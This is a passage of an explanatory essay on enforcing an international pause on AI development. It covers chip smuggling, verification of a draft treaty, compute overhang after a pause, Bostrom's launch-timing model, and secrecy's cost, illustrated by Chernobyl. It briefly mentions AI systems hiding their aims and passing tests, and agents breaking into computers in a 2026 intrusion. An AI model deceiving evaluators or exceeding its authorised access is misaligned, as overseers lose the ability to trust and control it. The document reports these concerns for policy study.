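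A later estimate is higher, though it covers a longer period and uses a different unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the computing capacity of an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, close to the low end of the range, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

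Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The alleged smuggling methods are simple. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California computer company, accusing him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. Prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers paperwork naming buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies to send the servers on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A larger case involves about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Bangkok. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the accused, who have links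 to the server maker Super Micro, allegedly peeled stickers off real Nvidia products with a hair dryer and put them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers. By November, the government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

For Chinese companies, renting computing time abroad was easier than smuggling chips because of the gap in the 2023 rule. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls announced a rule against this practice in a mid-November press release (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting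 GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of computing power (measured as "total processing performance"), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100 has 15,824 units, so a Chinese company can still rent the equivalent of about 758 H100s from a data centre before this requirement applies. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries.

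The smuggling figures show that large numbers of chips can get past controls when the destination country doesn't enforce them. They are weaker evidence about a worldwide halt, because China never agreed to the American controls and its police have no reason to search for smuggled chips. If China joined a treaty, it would be promising to find them. The smuggling would still make the treaty harder to verify, because smuggled chips often have no reliable records. American inspectors would need to confirm that China had declared hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners had concealed how they got them.

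### A secret programme inside a treaty

A government can also sign a ban and break it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents. The treaty provided for no routine inspections. Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but secretly researched weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, another of its senior scientists, who defected to Britain in 1989.

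The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, decades before the treaty. Much of its growth in the 1970s came from new hopes for genetic engineering. Soviet officials also suspected that the Americans, who had renounced biological weapons in 1969, were cheating. But the ban forced the Soviet Union to disguise its work, and without inspections it could do so for nearly two decades. Some other weapons bans held much better.

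A data centre is harder to disguise than a germ laboratory, but banned AI work can still hide among permitted work, just as a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine plant. The MIRI draft would let people go on using existing AI, and the chips running it would sit in the same kind of building as chips training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

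### Sabotage and buried sites

Some strategists would deter secret projects by threatening to wreck them. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) also accepts that military force might be necessary in extreme cases.

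Threats to attack data centres could lead governments to hide them, by building them under mountains or spreading chips over many small sites. Something similar has happened with nuclear programmes. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid pushed Iraq into a secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, where it operated for years before the United States bombed it in 2025.

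Threats of sabotage could also undermine inspections. The MIRI draft would require states to gather their chips at declared sites, partly because other states could then disable them quickly if a state broke the agreement. A government that feared a surprise attack would have a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

Burying a frontier data centre would be slow, because the builders would have to excavate a large space, bring in as much electricity as a small city uses and remove the heat. Rivals might notice before the work was finished, just as Western governments knew about Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before it began operating. A threat of sabotage may therefore work fairly well against the largest projects. It is much less useful against small sites, which are hard to find, and against research on better algorithms, which needs far fewer chips.

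### How long a hidden cluster would need

The best reply to the displacement argument is that advanced training is hard to hide. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips and depend on a few suppliers for memory and machinery, so governments could count new chips as they are made. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres.

MIRI's draft treaty relies on these facts. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility, and countries would have 120 days to comply.

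The time a hidden cluster would take to reach the limit is the number of operations divided by (chips × operations per second × utilisation). An H100 does about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic Scher and colleagues assume. They also assume 50% utilisation, or half the chips' theoretical speed. A cluster of 16 H100s therefore does 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. It reaches 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

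The table applies the same calculation to larger clusters. The power figures assume about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. The last column gives the judgements of Scher and colleagues.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Power | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 22 kilowatts | Very hard, and allowed without monitoring |
| 100 | 117 days | 140 kilowatts | Probably quite hard |
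| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 14 megawatts | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 140 megawatts | Easy |

The treaty is weakest in the middle of the table. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost roughly $30 million, which many companies and any government could afford. Such a cluster might go unnoticed and would exceed the treaty's limit in under two weeks.

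The cheat might not gain much, however. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which the largest companies had already exceeded by 2025, would take the 1,000 hidden chips more than three years and 100 chips about 32 years. The reply is therefore strong when the concern is a small group training a frontier model in secret.

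A ban is weaker against a state with a large undeclared stock of chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, one percent of the chips smuggled to China would be 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough to do 10²⁶ operations in about six months. They would need around 9 megawatts of power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of this size would be near the limit of what they could expect to detect.

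### How the reply weakens with time

Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, has since described several ways such a treaty could become unenforceable. His account deserves weight because he wants governments to keep the option of a halt.

The first problem is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a model to a given capability requires 10²⁴ operations today, or two years of computing on the 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring. If the requirement falls threefold each year, then after one year of progress the same chips could do it in eight months. After two years they would need 81 days, and after four years nine days. At the fastest estimated rate, they would need 12 days after one year.

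The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, but would then have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that advances general AI capabilities, a step they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and inspectors could interview them. Barnett acknowledges that this would be less effective if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. States might also refuse inspectors access to classified programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking human researchers would achieve far less.

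Another difficulty is distributed training, which splits one training run among clusters in different places, so no single site needs to be large. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s, about 1,000 chips in all, would reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days if they could work together with no loss of efficiency. The networks between sites are slower than the connections inside a data centre, which has held this method back. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and warns that frontier training could become much harder to detect within a decade.

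The MIRI draft would count clusters that worked together as one, so the practice would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to notice it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he says competent adversaries might evade such monitoring.

Open-weight models let a hidden lab skip most of the work of building a capable model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these models. Their draft would instead ban anyone from putting more than 10²³ operations into further training of an existing model. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days, so a person could break the ban without smuggling chips. The further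 training might not make the model dangerous, but it would start from capabilities that someone else had already paid to develop.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps only a few chips for a frontier model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 to train. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett writes that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody can reliably prove to other governments that every copy is gone. A ban imposed after such a model's release would have to control anyone with a few suitable chips.

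Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early, by tracking chips and keeping chip production concentrated, and decide later whether to impose a halt. He admits there is no clear point of no return, so governments might not know they had waited too long. This gives them a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but they have no obvious way to tell whether they are acting too soon.

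Barnett expects that controlling computing power would no longer work if algorithms kept improving until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

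## What happens when a pause ends, or never ends

Even if every country obeyed a pause, someone would eventually have to decide whether to lift it. Critics of pausing fear that AI might leap ahead once the restrictions end, because chips and training methods would have kept improving in the meantime. They also fear that nobody might ever be willing to lift the restrictions. A government that expects a dangerous leap has a reason to extend the pause.

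### How an overhang builds up

Nora Belrose, who also warned that a pause would push work elsewhere, used a calculation in 2023 to explain the leap that could follow one. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would double four times during a ten-year pause on training, so the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power at the end. After 20 years, it would buy 256 times as much.

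Belrose thought a sudden jump was dangerous because developers learn to control AI by testing a model, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can use well-tested models to help check the new one. After a big jump, they would have no experience of the models in between.

Better algorithms add to the overhang. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly two- to sixfold a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold. The gains from chips and algorithms multiply, because better chips lower the price of each operation and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. If chips improve by a factor *h* each year and algorithms by a factor *a*, then after *t* years a fixed budget goes (*h* × *a*)ᵗ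 times as far. The table uses 3 for *a*, and Belrose's rate makes *h* about 1.32.

| Length of pause | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 9 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 243 times | 970 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 59,000 times | 945,000 times |

The ten-year figure depends too heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement to be a forecast. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the combined gain would be about 16,000-fold, and at sixfold it would be nearly a billionfold. Direct measurements vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 each year, with a median of about 10, and describes its method as quite unreliable.

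*From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts normal progress at about 10 times a year, rounded down from the product of yearly gains from better hardware (1.5 times), growing investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). At that pace, a gain of 945,000 times is about six years of progress. A ten-year pause would therefore still leave AI about four years behind where it would have been, and the danger would come from six years of progress arriving very quickly.

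### What the calculation takes for granted

Belrose's example assumes that chips keep improving at the old rate. Most proposals for a pause leave hardware alone, because chips have many other uses. But AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a ban on training would probably reduce their orders and the money available for designing better chips. The size of the reduction depends on whether companies could still sell access to existing models. Geoffrey Irving argues that society could spend years adopting current models. That would make a recession less likely, but it would also keep chip factories busy and the overhang growing.

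Algorithms might improve more slowly too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from growing scale. Two changes could explain most of the gain between 2017 and 2023, and both help more as models get bigger. One is the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other is a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. If that is right, researchers confined to small models might find fewer improvements. But AI systems that do research could speed up progress even during a pause. MIRI's Peter Barnett thinks any halt of more than a few months would probably need limits on research. Those limits would also shrink the overhang.

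The calculation also assumes that the pause ends suddenly, but a government could raise the limit on training in steps. Spreading a sixteenfold hardware gain over five years would add growth of about 1.7 times a year. The computing power used for the largest training runs has recently grown about five times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The hardware part of the overhang would therefore be fairly easy to release slowly, but the algorithmic part is much larger. Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule, and a war or the discovery that someone was cheating could end a pause suddenly.

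Finally, developers may choose not to use the whole overhang to go faster. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab whose computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses half its computing power to make models more capable. If it waits a year, it has four times as much, so it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of the total and use much of the rest for safety research. In Gan's illustrative scenario, such a policy, with a delay of at most a year, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%.

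The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. The model also assumes that the danger of moving to stronger AI depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, so in the model a quick climb after a pause adds no danger of its own. Belrose's fear makes sense if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. That seems plausible, for instance because people need time to notice that something is wrong. A lab racing its rivals would also be tempted to put the full half into capability.

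### Did other technologies leap ahead after a pause?

If overhangs are common, we should find them in other technologies. In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, looked for cases in which an outside event halted progress, the technology's main input kept improving, and progress then caught up. He examined several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies, and reported in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that he had found no good example.

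The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a pause. The Second World War stopped new records after 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Real progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Two years of very fast gains followed, but they ended just short of the old trend. Few people spend serious money on land speed records, so the case is weak evidence about an industry that many governments consider vital.

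Heninger also considered Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more productive. Heninger had no usable data on the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

In the comments on the forum copy of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The treaties limited warships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then expanded its carrier fleet roughly eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger checked and found that the available tonnage figures were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. A naval historian in the discussion pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, so the war explains the surge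 at least as well as the treaties do.

This search is decent evidence that overhangs are uncommon, but weaker evidence about AI, because few governments have ever halted a technology of great strategic value and then let it resume. Another reader raised a stronger objection on the AI Impacts site, arguing that most technologies advance only as fast as people can work out better designs, so a pause leaves little progress to catch up on, while AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

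### How the overhang can end the pause

An overhang could cause trouble long before anyone lifts the restrictions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one of which is six months ahead. If the country behind started cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, and the leader would have that long to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so if the country behind started cheating after 24 months, it would catch up in 5.7 months.

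A shorter warning time requires more thorough, and so more expensive, monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, each country gains more from the agreement than it spends on monitoring until month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that period to nearly month 32, and doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, so their agreement would have to last 60 months.

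The dates are only illustrations, because they depend on assumptions about what each country wants. The more reliable conclusion is that a pause becomes easier to break as chips accumulate, so a long one needs either much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

### Why a pause might never end

One of Heninger's explanations for the lack of overhangs is also worrying. Governments seldom ban something for a fixed time and then lift the ban completely. The people who got the ban passed are still around when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. When a ban does end, stricter rules often replace it.

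Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Barnett who worked on the MIRI treaty), made the fullest version of this argument in 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no fixed end date. Governments might pass an open-ended ban, keep extending a temporary one, or set rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

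Barnett expected extensions because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. Many people who favour a pause fear that an AI will hide its real aims, even when examined closely. If so, good behaviour in tests proves little, because a deceptive system would also behave well. A law that required proof would then keep the pause in force until researchers could reliably read a system's aims from its inner workings, and Barnett doubted they would manage this within decades. Meanwhile the overhang would grow, and a restart would look more dangerous each year.

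His examples are mixed. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months. They never reopened, and the country closed its last plants in 2023. But Germany had already adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2002, so the pause mostly revived an older decision. Barnett also cites the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 and led to the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground. But the moratorium ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing and set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest ever exploded.

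Other pauses ended without anyone proving that the work was safe. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in 1974, and resumed most of them after agreeing on precautions at a conference the next year. The US government stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, once it had a review process. A law on AI could likewise require acceptable risk instead of proof of safety. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk from each company at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Companies could in principle meet such a cap, but assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody can yet measure. Similarly, Bostrom thinks that rules permitting advanced AI once it meets safety standards may be better than a ban in theory, but that officials would struggle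 to write precise enough criteria.

Barnett believes that an endless pause would need something close to a world government, since any country that broke it could become enormously rich. A pause that hard to sustain should also be fairly unlikely, which creates a tension in his argument. His estimate still holds because it covers any delay of more than ten years, which is much easier to achieve than a permanent one.

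The deeper disagreement is about how dangerous advanced AI is. If nobody can tell whether a system is hiding its aims, a cautious person will see a reason not to build it. Barnett thought in 2023 that the case for catastrophe was too abstract to justify decades of delay, partly because GPT-4 already seemed to understand ordinary morality. He accepted that a clearly imminent catastrophe would change his view. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents in 2026 is evidence that systems can understand rules and still break them, though it doesn't show that the agents were concealing a long-term plan.

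Delay can also become a habit. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, people think "not today". The people in charge might also always be fairly young and healthy, and so have the least to lose by waiting.

### Bostrom's timing model

How long a pause should last depends on what people lose by waiting. Bostrom tries to calculate this for people alive today. In his simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does.

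- Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. World life expectancy is about 73, and half of all people are younger than their early thirties.
- With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People of that age in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who faced that risk for ever would live about 1,400 more years on average.
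- The launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once.

If *x* is the risk of death from launching, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching gives more if *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, so a person who cared only about expected years of life would accept a risk of death of up to about 97%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The model also assumes that everyone benefits. If only one person in a hundred got the treatment and the rest still had 40 years left to live, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, and the limit would be about 25%.

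### Why the model favours a short, late pause

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Bostrom's next version adds time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and let safety work reduce that risk at a continuous rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The expected years of life from launching at time *t* are:

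E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives a rule to launch once the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The table applies this rule to a risk that starts at 50%.

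| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

Waiting leads to deaths for little gain when safety work achieves almost nothing, and the wait is short when that work goes very fast. The longest delays come when safety work progresses at a moderate speed.

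The case for a late pause rests on how safety progress is likely to unfold. Before a system exists, researchers can only study weaker models and guess which methods will still work. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, about another year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. If the risk is 20% and a month of work removes a tenth of it, waiting that month raises everyone's chance of surviving the launch by two percentage points, while about 0.2% of people die at the model's death rate. Later, if the risk is 5% and a whole year removes only a tenth of it, waiting that year raises the chance of survival by half a point, while 2.5% of the population dies. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years,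 and in some it is better to speed up before the system exists to reach the productive stage sooner.

A short pause would also create a small overhang. At the rates used earlier, a budget would go about four times as far after a one-year pause. The gain could be much larger if AI were already automating research by then, so a pause may help safety most when algorithms are improving fastest.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. A death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most deaths happen in old age. Using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the 7.3-year wait in the table to between 12 and 13 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the correction clearly favours a longer wait.

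### People the model leaves out

In the model, extinction takes about 40 years of life from each living person, and people who would never be born count for nothing. If a year's delay reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million of today's eight billion people on average, while about 62 million people die during the year, so the lives saved and lost are fairly close. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives and those lives count, the same percentage point is worth another ten billion lives, and the deaths during the delay hardly affect the answer. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count. He planned a matching analysis that included them but has since said that it might never be done. He also advises readers not to fixate on the model's specific numbers.

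Some people reject calculations about the far future altogether. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that almost nobody would support a catastrophic war because of benefits predicted over the next billion years, since nobody can make such predictions. This is a good objection to claims about how a delay would shape distant societies, but it is weaker against arguments about extinction, whose main long-term effect is easy to predict.

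Olle Haggstrom objects that the model ignores what living people want. Many care about their descendants and about humanity's survival, and he thinks most would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. One difficulty with a vote is that the young and healthy could outvote people who are old or seriously ill, who have the most to gain from an early launch.

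Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could rebuild, while a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave none. Bostrom replied to critics that the calculation covers only life expectancy and doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. His later models account for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have, which modestly lengthens the recommended delays.

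The model also barely accounts for other ways of living longer. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom accepts this. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, because most people alive today could then expect to live that long.

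## How secrecy hides mistakes

Bostrom's case for a short, late pause assumes that researchers will find faults quickly once they have the finished system. That works only if people who can fix the faults hear about them, and fear can prevent that. A company that considers its model dangerous has a reason to let fewer people examine it, and a government that considers a whole technology dangerous has a reason to classify research on it. Even if they are right about the danger, this secrecy can leave mistakes uncorrected.

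### Five kinds of secret

An AI company can keep several different things to itself, and some are much easier to justify than others.

- Secrecy makes most sense for a model's weights. A thief who copies the file has the whole model, can train away its safeguards and can pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies. Outsiders can still test the model through a service that the company controls, although they can't study its inner workings as closely.
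- A dangerous capability involves both a method and a fact. Publishing the exact instructions that get a model to write attack software would help attackers at once. Announcing that the model can write such software gives defenders time to prepare, though it also lets rivals know that the feat is possible.
- Secrecy about a safety flaw makes sense for a while. Researchers who find a hole in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish later, often after 90 days. The wait protects users only because the maker knows about the hole and can repair it.
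- It is hard to justify hiding an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into somebody's computers, from the victim, who needs to close the hole. Other companies also need to know, in case their own agents do the same. Details that would help a copycat can wait until the victim has made repairs.
- Companies in a race may hide the very existence of a system, because rivals can't respond to something they haven't heard of. Regulators can't ask about it either.

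### How a fault survives

Secrecy can break the process of fixing a fault at any point. Someone has to notice the fault, see that it matters and report it to a person who can change the design. Someone else has to check that the change happened, and everybody running a similar system has to hear about it.

Suppose each person who examines a system has a 10% chance of noticing a certain fault. The chance that five independent reviewers would all miss it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For fifty reviewers, it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Real reviewers are less independent, since people with the same training overlook the same things. An outsider with poor access may also have much less than a 10% chance of noticing the fault.

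The calculation also leaves out people who find a fault and do nothing. Repairs cost money, and if the fault is kept secret, outsiders don't know to demand them. This happened in the Soviet nuclear industry.

### The control rods at Chernobyl

In a nuclear reactor, particles called neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons and keep a chain reaction going. Operators slow the reaction by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency they lower all the rods. In the Soviet RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl in Ukraine, inserting them all could briefly speed the reaction up. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why.

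Most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began to fall, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel, and the reaction there sped up until the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

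Soviet engineers had several warnings about the RBMK reactor. In November 1975, an RBMK at the Leningrad plant had an accident and released radioactive material. Within months, members of an official commission understood that the design was at fault and recommended work on a faster emergency system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. According to a later Soviet inquiry report, which the IAEA reprinted, the people in charge of RBMK plants never learned the real causes.

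In late 1983, engineers measured the rod effect while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded two and a half years later. The design organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could pull all the way out, but it never imposed the limit.

The measurements may have looked reassuring. When engineers lowered only the 24 emergency rods, the reaction rose by about 3% of the increase that makes a reactor's power run away almost instantly, according to a Soviet text translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl. When they dropped all the rods together, including some that were already partway in, they saw no rise. The advisory group found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

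On 26 April 1986, during a test at Chernobyl, the power at Unit 4 fell far below the planned level. The operators brought it partway back with almost all the rods out of the core, although a rule required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in. They thought the rule was meant to help them spread the power evenly. The equipment that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it. When the rods went down, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The advisory group concluded that the effect of inserting the rods was probably decisive, although it could not be certain what started the surge.

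Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, later complained in Nuclear Engineering International that nothing in the RBMK documents warned that the emergency system could have the opposite of its intended effect. He had a strong motive to blame the designers because he went to prison over the accident. But the advisory group also found that the operators did not understand why the 15-rod rule mattered for safety.

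The Soviet government then hid the flaw from the world. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, its experts blamed an unlikely series of violations by the operators and did not mention the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible and repeated it in their first report. Western analysts later had trouble reproducing the power surge in their calculations and proposed the rod effect as the missing cause. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. In their 1992 report, the advisers withdrew several accusations against the operators. For example, they had accused the operators of breaking a rule against running the reactor at low power, but no such rule existed.

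Within about a year, outsiders with incomplete data identified a fault that insiders had left alone since 1983. This is strong evidence that outside review is valuable, but weaker evidence that secrecy caused the accident, because the designers had told the plants about the rods and nobody followed up. The Soviet Union had no strong, independent nuclear regulator, and managers were under pressure to keep producing power. The Soviet industry also failed to act on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, which were openly available.

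### The physicists who stopped publishing

Scientists afraid of Hitler were the first to try to keep nuclear physics secret. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction might release enormous energy, and he later persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. After German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, Szilard asked physicists at Columbia University in New York to keep further results to themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!", dismissing the request.

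In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart recounts that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard both considered themselves cautious. Fermi thought caution meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would work. By March 1939, experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to prove priority, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

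British and American physicists agreed to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and the team doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the crucial result was already public. In April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

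Szilard had more success after the war started. In 1940 he persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper that pointed towards plutonium, which later fuelled the Nagasaki bomb. That June, as the German army overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before publishing them. Within weeks, a committee of physicists was censoring the whole field without government help.

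Physicists in the United States withheld one result that may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a suitable material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American measurement could have corrected their mistake. Secrecy prevents the correction of errors, and in this case that helped the Allies.

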